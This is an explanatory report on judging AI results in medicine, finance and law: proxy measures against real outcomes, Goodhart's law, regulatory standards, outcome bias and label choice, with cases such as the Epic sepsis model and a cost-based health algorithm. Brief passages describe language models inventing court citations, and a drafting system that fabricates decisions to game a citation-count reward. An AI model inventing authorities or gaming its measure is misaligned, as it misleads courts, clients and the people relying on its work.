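# What counts as a successful AI result in finance, health care and legal work

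## What it means for an AI result to succeed

Hospitals, investment firms and law offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, choose trades and draft legal documents. Developers and buyers mostly judge these systems by what they can measure quickly, such as how often a prediction matched the record, how much a strategy would have earned in past markets or how well a document reads. But patients want to recover, investors want a profit after costs, and clients want briefs that a judge will find sound. Systems that do well on the quick measures often achieve these results too, but a system can score well without helping anyone.

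Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version on 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. By their figures, the alert agreed with the patient's record in about 93% of visits. But it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Accuracy is the proxy measure here, an easier-to-measure substitute for the result people want. The target outcome, the real-world result the work is meant to bring about, is a patient who gets treatment sooner and survives.

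In finance, the target outcome is a gain that a client can earn from today onwards, after costs and at a risk the client has accepted. The usual proxy is a simulated return. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five trading systems over two six-month periods in which the market rose by almost the same amount. All five used GPT-4o, a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text) whose training data ended in October 2023. Their total returns were between 50% and 72% lower in late 2024 than in 2021, a year the training data could have covered. The paper attributes the drop to memorised prices. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that market conditions also change between periods, so a drop alone cannot prove memorisation. Whatever the cause, an investor who trusted the 2021 returns would have expected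 far too much.

A language model can draft a legal brief for a lawyer in clean prose, with the right headings and confident citations, and still cite a decision that no court ever issued. Polish is only a proxy for success. A brief succeeds when it gives the court the client's best honest argument, based on law that exists. Winning is not quite the right measure, because one side in a contested case usually loses, sometimes with excellent counsel.

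Each of these is a superficial success, meaning a good result on a proxy measure without the corresponding gain in the target outcome. This can happen without anyone cheating. Genuine success means achieving the target outcome in a way that the profession's duties permit. By this definition, a fund manager who beats the market by trading on inside information has not succeeded, even if the client is happy, and neither has a surgeon who cures a patient after ignoring a refusal of consent.

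### From output to outcome

An AI system in these fields rarely affects the outcome directly. It produces an output, such as a risk score or a draft, which somebody uses to make a decision. The outcome depends on that decision and on many other factors. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes medical care this way, as "an unbroken chain of antecedent means followed by intermediate ends", each of which serves some further end. An evaluator can test an AI system at any link in this chain.

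| | Output | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | A risk score. Test: does it match the patient's later record? | Staff examine and treat. Test: do antibiotics start sooner? | The patient recovers. Test: do fewer patients die? |
| Trading system | A proposed trade. Test: what would it have earned in past markets? | A manager commits money. Test: at what price and cost did the trade go through? | The client is better off. Test: what is left after costs, and at what risk? |
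| Legal draft | A brief with citations. Test: does each citation exist and support its sentence? | A lawyer checks, corrects and files. Test: which errors remain in the filed version? | The court rules on an accurate account of the law. Test: does the argument stand up to the opponent and the judge? |

Medicine has defined success in the most detail. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) used a six-level scale to sort published studies of 173 AI products certified for sale in Europe. The lowest level covers whether the software works at all, and the next covers how accurate it is on its own. The higher levels cover whether radiologists diagnose better with it, whether treatment changes, whether patients live longer or better, and whether the benefit to society justifies the cost. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review, 57% measured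 stand-alone accuracy and about 24% reached any level above it. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed paper. Their search ended in March 2023, and they note that large breast-screening studies have since provided stronger evidence in that one area.

The thin upper levels matter more because success at one link often fails to carry over to the next. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe a randomised trial in which 50 physicians showed no statistically significant improvement in reasoning when they used a language model instead of conventional resources, although the model did well when tested alone. A strong output therefore need not produce a better decision. Further along the chain, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, describe a trial in which AI reading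 of heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. They still marked the evidence down as indirect, because finding more disease does not by itself show that patients became healthier.

A low score on a proxy is also weak grounds for rejecting a system. Baydili and colleagues point out that a model with only modest gains in accuracy may be worth having if it reliably identifies when treatment should change and if the benefit of changing it outweighs the harm.

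### Process measures and labels

Donabedian listed several problems with judging care by outcomes alone. Many things besides care affect whether a patient recovers, the relevant outcome may take decades to appear, and a bad aggregate result does not show which step went wrong. Evaluators therefore also use process measures, which record how well people did the work, such as whether a treatment plan followed guidelines, regardless of the result. Unlike a death count, a process measure can show that a physician whose patient died had still practised good medicine by giving the right drug.

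Process measures reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote the standard. The treatment of hips dislocated from birth is an example, although Donabedian cites it to show that even outcomes can be disputed as criteria of success. Fixing the joint in a set position counted as good medicine for white patients, but it could disable Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle. A reviewer who checked only whether doctors followed the standard would have approved the treatment for both groups. Donabedian concluded that outcomes remain "the ultimate validators" of care but should be used with discernment. A process measure therefore deserves trust to the extent that somebody has shown that the process helps people like those now receiving it.

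Predictive systems add another stand-in, the label, which is the recorded value that developers train a system to reproduce and then score it against. Labels frequently record somebody's earlier judgement, even though they look like facts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic model at four American health systems. The study counted a patient as septic if organ function worsened by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection, and counted an infection as suspected only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Under that definition, a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated is counted as not having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which every automated method of labelling sepsis shares to some degree. A model could match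 such labels perfectly and still miss the patients whom staff missed, who have the most to gain from a warning.

### Four ways in which score and outcome part

Sometimes developers or evaluators choose the wrong target. Donabedian mentions studies that measured success by survival for conditions that seldom kill but often disable. A system built to that criterion could score almost perfectly while its patients became disabled. More data and a better algorithm would not help, because they would make the system better at meeting the wrong criterion.

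A model may predict the right thing but be tested in a way that differs from how it is used. The area under the curve (AUC), a common score for predictive models, is the probability that a model ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) obtained an AUC of 0.86 for the second Epic model when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 for the same model when they counted every score it produced. A nurse on the ward sees scores one after another and cannot know which will be the highest, so the lower figure is closer to her experience of the alert.

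A measure can also become unreliable when a system is optimised against it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Xu and colleagues report that the developers of FinMem, a trading system, chose its risk setting by looking for the highest cumulative return during the test itself, so the final score partly reflects that search.

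Why this happens has at least four answers, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) takes from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the top scorer from many candidates picks partly for lucky error. FinMem's setting is open to this suspicion.
- Extremal: measure and goal go together in the ordinary range and separate outside it. A brief with ten citations may well be better than a brief with two, but nobody wants one with four hundred.
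- Causal: the measure accompanies the goal without producing it. Careful lawyers format their citations neatly, and neat formatting does not make research careful.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure, as a vendor might by tuning a product to the one public test that buyers look up.

A successful pilot project is poor evidence about a system that its developers then train much harder on the same score. *Embedded Agency* explains that, in the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a proxy may show no sign of failing while optimisation is weak and then break down, with little or no warning, once optimisation becomes strong.

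El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. If M is the measure, G the goal and D the discrepancy, then M = G + D, so choosing the candidate with the highest M favours both a high G and a high D. If very large values of D almost never occur, a high M still mostly reflects a high G. If D has a long tail, meaning that huge discrepancies are rare but not negligible, a wide enough search will find them, and the top-ranked candidates will be mostly those with large errors. In legal work, for example, a developer might reward a drafting system for each citation. Extra citations soon stop improving the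 brief, which is the weak form. If the system starts inventing court decisions to raise the count, the brief gets worse as its score rises, which is the strong form.

Finally, a good output may not change what people do. In a Norwegian trial that Jain and colleagues review, physiotherapists with an AI tool for muscle and joint pain used it mainly to reinforce their existing practice, and their patients reported no greater overall improvement than patients in usual care. Jain and colleagues argue against simply having staff follow the advice more often, since clinicians may reject a recommendation because of the patient's wishes, another illness or information unavailable to the model. The rate at which people accept a system's advice is only a proxy for success, and a hospital that set out to raise it would risk making it a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law).

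Evaluators should identify which of these problems has occurred, because they need very different repairs. If the target was poorly chosen, the developers have to start again. If the test was unrealistic, evaluators need a new one, and the system may not need to change. If training or selection has made a measure unreliable, evaluators need evidence that was not used in either. If good advice changes nothing, they need to study the ward or office where it is given. One product can have several of these problems at once, as the first Epic sepsis model arguably did. Wong and colleagues list non-clinical labels among the possible reasons for its poor performance, and Ostermayer and colleagues found that half of its alerts in sepsis cases came after the sepsis had begun.

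### Why these three fields are hard cases

Feedback on AI results in medicine, finance and law is often slow, and some of it never comes. A bank that turns down a loan application does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid. When a lawsuit settles, nobody learns how the judge would have ruled on the brief. Trading systems get new prices every second, but the model may have memorised prices from before its training ended. A test that excludes those prices can use only the months since then, which may not include a crash. Xu and colleagues found ten eligible papers that tested trading systems on real market prices, and in eight of them the longest continuous test ran for less than a year. Buyers have to decide before outcomes are known, so they rely on proxies, and a bad proxy can go unchallenged for longer when outcomes are slow.

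Errors also harm people who did not choose the system. A patient did not select the alert, a client may not know that software drafted the brief, and a pension-fund member is even further removed from the decision to use the software. These people can seldom inspect the output or compare it with an alternative, so vendors face less of the usual pressure from dissatisfied customers. A vendor can sell a product with a good accuracy score for years before the people it fails have any way to notice.

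A professional who answers for the work stands between the system and the people its output affects. Physicians and lawyers practise under a licence, and people who manage or advise on other people's money generally need official authorisation. Their duties stay the same when a machine produces the first draft. This safeguards the public, and it also changes what professionals need from an AI system. If its output is usually right but gives no sign of when it is wrong, the professional who signs the work has to check all of it, and the system saves no time if checking takes as long as doing the work.

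## What professional rules require of a correct result

A professional who signs an AI system's output is responsible for it under rules that mostly predate such systems. These rules define acceptable work in three ways. An outcome standard depends on results, such as whether borrowers repaid or patients recovered. A conduct standard concerns how carefully somebody acted, given what they knew at the time. A reason-giving standard requires the explanation for a decision to be true and usable by the person who receives it. A system can meet one standard and fail another, so developers can't build to a single definition of "correct". American regulators also rewrote several of the rules in 2025 and 2026, and many older summaries describe rules that no longer apply.

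### Finance

A bank that uses a model to approve loans or estimate losses can lose money if the model is wrong or staff misuse it. Supervisors call this model risk. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), dated April 17, 2026, replaced it. Validation still has the three parts that Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, lists for SR 11-7: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

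Suppose a model predicts that 4% of the borrowers in a score band will default. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers check whether the data, assumptions and design choices behind the 4% make sense for these borrowers. For outcomes analysis, they compare the 4% with the share who actually defaulted. For ongoing monitoring, they check whether the figure still holds after conditions change, such as when the bank starts lending online or unemployment rises. Each check can catch problems the others miss. A close match with defaults on loans made in calm years doesn't show how the model will behave in a recession, and a well-argued design can still produce inaccurate predictions.

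The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts in the subject who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed. They warn that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank applies it to the wrong task.

The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor handling of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they are excluded because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning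 credit score but not a language model that drafts the credit officer's memo.

Bank examiners have started asking about such systems anyway. In June 2026, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. The OCC followed in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says examiners are to look mainly at what a system's actions could cause, how freely it acts and whether human oversight works. An agent that can start customer payments may therefore rank as riskier than a more sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Under the framework, validating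 a system once may not be enough if its answers vary from run to run or its vendor keeps changing it. But the framework creates no standard that banks must meet, so examiners still have no agreed threshold for deciding whether a generative system is acceptable.

The duty to explain a refusal of credit is much firmer. Regulation B, the binding rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns somebody down to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a compliance note from the trade body America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the rule that says citing internal policy or a failed credit score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, gives the official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. It adds that the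 reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender can simply give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without explaining why it counted against the applicant.

Older articles on AI lending often rely on two CFPB circulars, from 2022 and 2023, that applied this duty to complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The duty still applies because the withdrawals did not change regulations or official interpretations, as the consumer advocates at NCLC (2025) point out.

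Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a new rule removed an outcome standard, the "effects test", from Regulation B effective July 21, 2026. Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a policy that was neutral on its face fell much harder on, for example, one racial group. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule as a whole guts the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending. Under this regulation, a lender that uses a credit model is still accountable for how it treats applicants, but unequal results alone no longer establish a violation.

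Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019, sets a standard of conduct for brokers who recommend investments to individual customers. The broker must use reasonable care to understand the product's risks, rewards and costs, must have a reasonable basis for thinking it suits the customer, and may not put the firm's interests first. The test applies at the time of the recommendation, so the investment's later gains or losses do not determine whether the broker complied.

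In Britain, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their own financial objectives. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought the duty into force in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for older products no longer on sale.

### Health care

In American law, a product's intended use largely determines whether it is a medical device and what its maker has to prove about it. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared software to move suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's queue, that clearance does not cover ruling a stroke out, even if the algorithm could do both. The maker's advertising matters too. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the claims made about even lower-risk software, or its functions, can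 bring it under FDA oversight, for instance if they suggest use in time-critical situations.

Taken literally, FDA regulations define a medical device's safety and effectiveness by what happens to patients. A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. In practice, most AI devices reach the market by a shorter route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker can usually do that with evidence of accuracy, without showing that patients live longer or feel better.

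The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on January 7, 2026, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin (2026). The guidance had described how developers could show that a program's output is linked to the patient's condition, is computed correctly, and serves its purpose in the patients concerned. The legal test of safety and effectiveness stayed the same, but developers now have less official advice on how to meet it.

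Some software is exempt from these requirements. In 2016 Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients, from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. One is that it must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Another, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that nobody relies primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

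The FDA's current reading of the criteria is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on January 6. The FDA will now ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that the new text never specifically mentions AI and that the agency issued it without public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

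Under the exemption, the maker need not prove to the FDA that the product works if the physician can check its reasoning. That is sensible if physicians do check. But the criterion concerns whether the maker intends to make checking possible, and a busy physician may accept a well-presented recommendation without reading the explanation. People tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than they should, which researchers call automation bias. Showing a single recommendation probably makes physicians more likely to accept it unchecked, because they have no other option on the screen to compare it with.

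Physicians must meet the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent colleague in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. The standard comes mostly from court decisions on malpractice. A patient who sues generally has to prove that the physician fell below it and that this caused an injury. Neither a death nor carelessness is therefore enough by itself to establish malpractice. A careless physician whose patient recovers completely has breached the standard but usually owes no compensation. When a physician uses an AI system, the test is still whether a competent physician would have followed its advice for that patient.

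### Law

American lawyers follow state rules of professional conduct, which are mostly based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to be competent, which means bringing the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the matter reasonably requires, whether or not the lawyer wins.

Under Rule 1.2(a), which developers of legal AI could easily overlook, the client decides the objectives of the work, and the lawyer must consult the client about how to pursue them. A tenant facing eviction may care less about winning than about getting three months to find another flat. A system trained on past judgments to maximise the chance of a favourable ruling would serve that tenant badly, however good its predictions, because the tenant never chose that goal. Rule 3.3, on candour, limits the client's freedom. A lawyer may not knowingly make a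 false statement of law or fact to a court, and must disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not mentioned it. A brief that omits such authority can therefore be improper even if it is persuasive and everything in it is accurate.

The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion is advisory and does not bind courts. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Ideas for structuring an argument may need little verification, while anything submitted to a court needs careful review, including its citations.

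Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure binds lawyers in federal civil cases. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence. Rule 3.3 depends on what the lawyer knows, so a lawyer who honestly believes an invented case is real may not breach it by citing the case, but must correct the error after learning the truth. Rule 11 covers most of these situations, because a lawyer who never looked the case up has not made a reasonable inquiry. Courts have repeatedly sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for false citations.

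### Three kinds of standard

| Standard | Finance | Health care | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Outcomes analysis of bank models; UK Consumer Duty | Safety and effectiveness of devices | None: the client sets the goal, but no rule obliges the lawyer to reach it |
| Conduct | Conceptual soundness and monitoring of bank models; Regulation Best Interest | Standard of care | Competence (Rule 1.1); reasonable inquiry (Federal Rule 11) |
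| Reason-giving | Notice of reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | A basis that clinicians can review (exempt decision support) | Candour to the court (Rule 3.3) |

The categories overlap somewhat. Rule 11, for example, concerns both how the lawyer prepared and whether the argument has a basis in law. The standards in the outcome row apply to a portfolio of loans, a population of patients or a firm's customers, and none guarantees the result of a single case. Physicians and lawyers control the care they take in a case but only partly control how it ends, so rules about individual cases nearly always concern conduct or reasons.

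Reasons also play a different role in law than in the other two fields. A lender's reasons accompany a decision that would exist without them, whereas a brief consists of reasons for the court to rule a certain way. If the cases it cites are imaginary, the judge has nothing left to rely on, even if the client deserved to win.

### A correct refusal with the wrong reasons

Suppose a lender's model turns down a musician mainly because people in his profession have often failed to repay, but the lender's letter gives insufficient projected income as the reason. This example adapts one from the CFPB's withdrawn 2023 circular, quoted in JD Supra's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*. Suppose also that the model predicts risk accurately, so that borrowers with similar scores who did get loans defaulted at the predicted rate.

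The model passes outcomes analysis. It may well pass on conduct too, if the bank chose the data carefully, had independent experts challenge the design and kept monitoring the results. The refusal still breaks Regulation B, because the letter names a factor that was not the basis for the decision. The musician might take on extra teaching to raise his income, apply again and be refused again. If the bank's file wrongly listed his profession, he would have no reason to correct it.

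Sometimes the lender can fix the letter and leave the model alone, but only if it can find out what the reasons were. This is harder than it looks, even for a simple scorecard that adds up points. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The figures below are invented and use a pass mark of 100 points.

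| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 20 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| Card balances | 25 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| Late payments | 30 | 40 | 10 | 45 | 15 |

The first method ranks card balances as the main reason and length of residence last, while the second ranks length of residence first. A lender that listed only two reasons would send different letters depending on the method, and the commentary allows both methods. So a refusal can have more than one accurate explanation. This doesn't help the lender in the musician's case, because profession and income are different factors however they are ranked.

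In a more complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others. If a model refuses applicants only when high debt coincides with a recent change of job, neither factor can be assigned a fixed number of points. Developers have techniques for estimating how much each factor contributed, but these can disagree. A language model could write a fluent letter from the application file, and its reasons might convince a loan officer, but the letter would violate Regulation B unless those reasons were the factors that the system scored. The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to interpret, so a lender that cannot recover the real reasons cannot lawfully use the model for refusals, however accurate it is.

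A lender could also refuse people on a foolish criterion and still satisfy the duty to give reasons by disclosing it truthfully. The CFPB's commentary requires a lender to disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Honest reasons let applicants and regulators see how a decision was made, but somebody still has to judge whether it was a good one.

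### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People tend to judge a decision by how one case turned out, even when the person deciding could not have known the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this error, called outcome bias, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their scenarios, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision more favourably when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

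Experts also let the outcome of a decision affect how they judge it. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney had 112 anaesthesiologists review cases with two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Physicians like these review care for hospitals and testify in malpractice cases, so having experts score an AI system's decisions does not remove this bias if they can see how each case ended.

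Judging professional work by its outcome can make good work look bad and bad work look good. A lawyer can argue a case well and lose it, and a patient can die after correct treatment. A fund manager whose client agreed to hold only safe government bonds can also put the money into a risky company and make a large profit. The manager still exposed the client to a loss she had declined to risk, and would have had no defence if the company had failed. A vendor who advertises an AI system with one saved patient or one very profitable trade encourages buyers to judge the system by a single outcome.

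Outcomes are still useful as evidence, but how useful depends on how many there are. Suppose that the operation with the 8% death rate kills 20% of patients when the surgeon has poor judgement about whom to operate on, and that a reviewer initially believes one surgeon in ten has poor judgement. After a single death, the probability that this surgeon does rises from 10% to about 22%, so the surgeon's judgement is still probably fine. If 20 of the surgeon's first 100 patients die, the probability rises above 99%. This calculation assumes that the patients were equally ill and that their cases were independent, which real reviewers have to check. Outcomes analysis can likewise avoid outcome bias because it compares predictions with results over many cases instead of relying on any single one.

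### Following the rules while clients are harmed

Conduct standards have the opposite weakness, because a firm can follow every required step and still leave its clients worse off, particularly if it treats completing the paperwork as its whole duty. A broker can disclose a conflict of interest in a document that no customer reads. A bank can name an employee as the human reviewer of an AI system and then send her four hundred decisions a day, and an auditor who checks only that the reviewer exists would find nothing wrong. Steptoe, writing about the OCC's framework, says that naming a reviewer may achieve little if that person lacks the information, authority or practical ability to step in.

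Outcomes analysis is a partial answer because it compares the model's results with actual events, which the bank's documents cannot change. Under the 2026 guidance, it also helps to check whether expert judgement was right when a model's design relies heavily on it.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's results with its objectives, which the bank chooses. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while the 2011 letter referred to adverse consequences more generally. A bank might use a model to find people who will keep paying a very expensive loan for years without ever clearing it. The model's predictions could be excellent and the bank's profits healthy. Outcomes analysis would confirm that the model meets the bank's objective, but it would not show how the loans affected the borrowers' finances, which were never part of that objective.

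Under the Consumer Duty, the outcome that counts is the customer's. Firms must monitor whether customers are getting good results, look for groups who do worse than others, and act on what they find. The board must review the evidence at least once a year. If a British lender introduced a chatbot for borrowers who had fallen behind on payments, it would have to check more than politeness and waiting times. It would need to know whether those borrowers ended up with repayment plans they could keep, and whether people who struggle with written English did as well as the rest.

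The Duty avoids outcome bias because it does not require firms to guarantee good outcomes. The FCA judges firms by what could reasonably be expected of them and by whether they could have foreseen the harm. An investor who understood a fund's risks and lost money in a falling market has not necessarily received a bad outcome in the FCA's sense. But if customers keep losing money on a product they misunderstood, the firm has a problem under the Duty, even if every customer signed the right form.

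Enforcement is the weaker part. Customers cannot sue for breach of the Duty itself, so they depend on complaints and on the regulator's attention. The firm also chooses most of the measures it uses to monitor outcomes. A mortgage sold this year may run until the 2050s, and in the meantime the firm will count complaints, cancellations and missed payments. A lender that records only whether borrowers repaid will not know if some sold their cars to make the payments.

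## Choosing what the system is asked to predict

A lender that records only repayment also limits what it can train a model to predict. Developers need a label for each past case, and they usually take it from a database set up for another purpose, such as billing. No database has a column for "this loan was good for the borrower" or "this patient needed more help", so developers pick a column that seems close enough, and the model learns to predict that column.

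Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for turning a broad aim into a quantity that a system can predict. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied this process at an American company where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. The company, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor or limited credit histories who wanted to finance a car, and sold those details to dealers as leads. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

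CarCorp staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so it had too little data to predict that. It did have a rough credit score for about one lead in ten, and people in the trade believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval. So the team tried to predict which of the remaining leads scored above 500. Many known scores came as a range of 476 to 525, which includes scores on both sides of the cut-off, and the best model for sorting those leads did slightly better than chance. The company halted the project about two months later.

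The staff had defined quality as a dealer's willingness to lend, then as a credit score, and finally as a score above 500. Each substitution was reasonable at the time, but by the end a person with a score of 480 counted as a bad lead even if a dealer would happily have financed them. Nobody had asked whether the loan would benefit the buyer, because "quality" had meant quality for the dealer from the start. Passi and Barocas report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of these choices, which depended far more on what data they had and the price of getting more.

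They don't claim that either version was clearly fairer. Matching people to dealers by past approvals would give more applicants a chance, but it would repeat any prejudices the dealers had. The cut-off at 500 shuts out everyone below it, but it might lead dealers to consider people above it whom they would otherwise have passed over.

Medical labels involve similar choices. A developer can define sepsis by billing codes, surveillance definitions, clinicians' notes or the treatment patients received. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) points out that each definition produces a different model. Two vendors' "sepsis predictors" could therefore predict different things.

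### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

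The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next, and did not use race.

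Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar among Black patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

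The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, so a reviewer who tested only its cost predictions would have found little wrong. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, the following year's care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

Hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including difficulty with transport or getting time off work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost reproduces the effects of all of these. A patient who had never managed to see a specialist had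 a lower predicted cost, so the software ranked her as less in need of help.

Doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores, and the difference could easily be chance. This should worry a hospital that relies on human review to catch a bad label, although enrolment also depended on things like which clinic a patient attended.

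The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
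| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive and sick patients fairly well, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest. A buyer who compared only the models' predictive scores might have seen little reason to prefer one. Even the highest share of Black patients was lower than in the earlier simulation, which used illnesses recorded during the year in question, information no model has in advance.

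The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They kept the rest of the method the same, so this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap. The reduction doesn't show that patients became healthier, which would require following the people whom the new scores brought into the programme.

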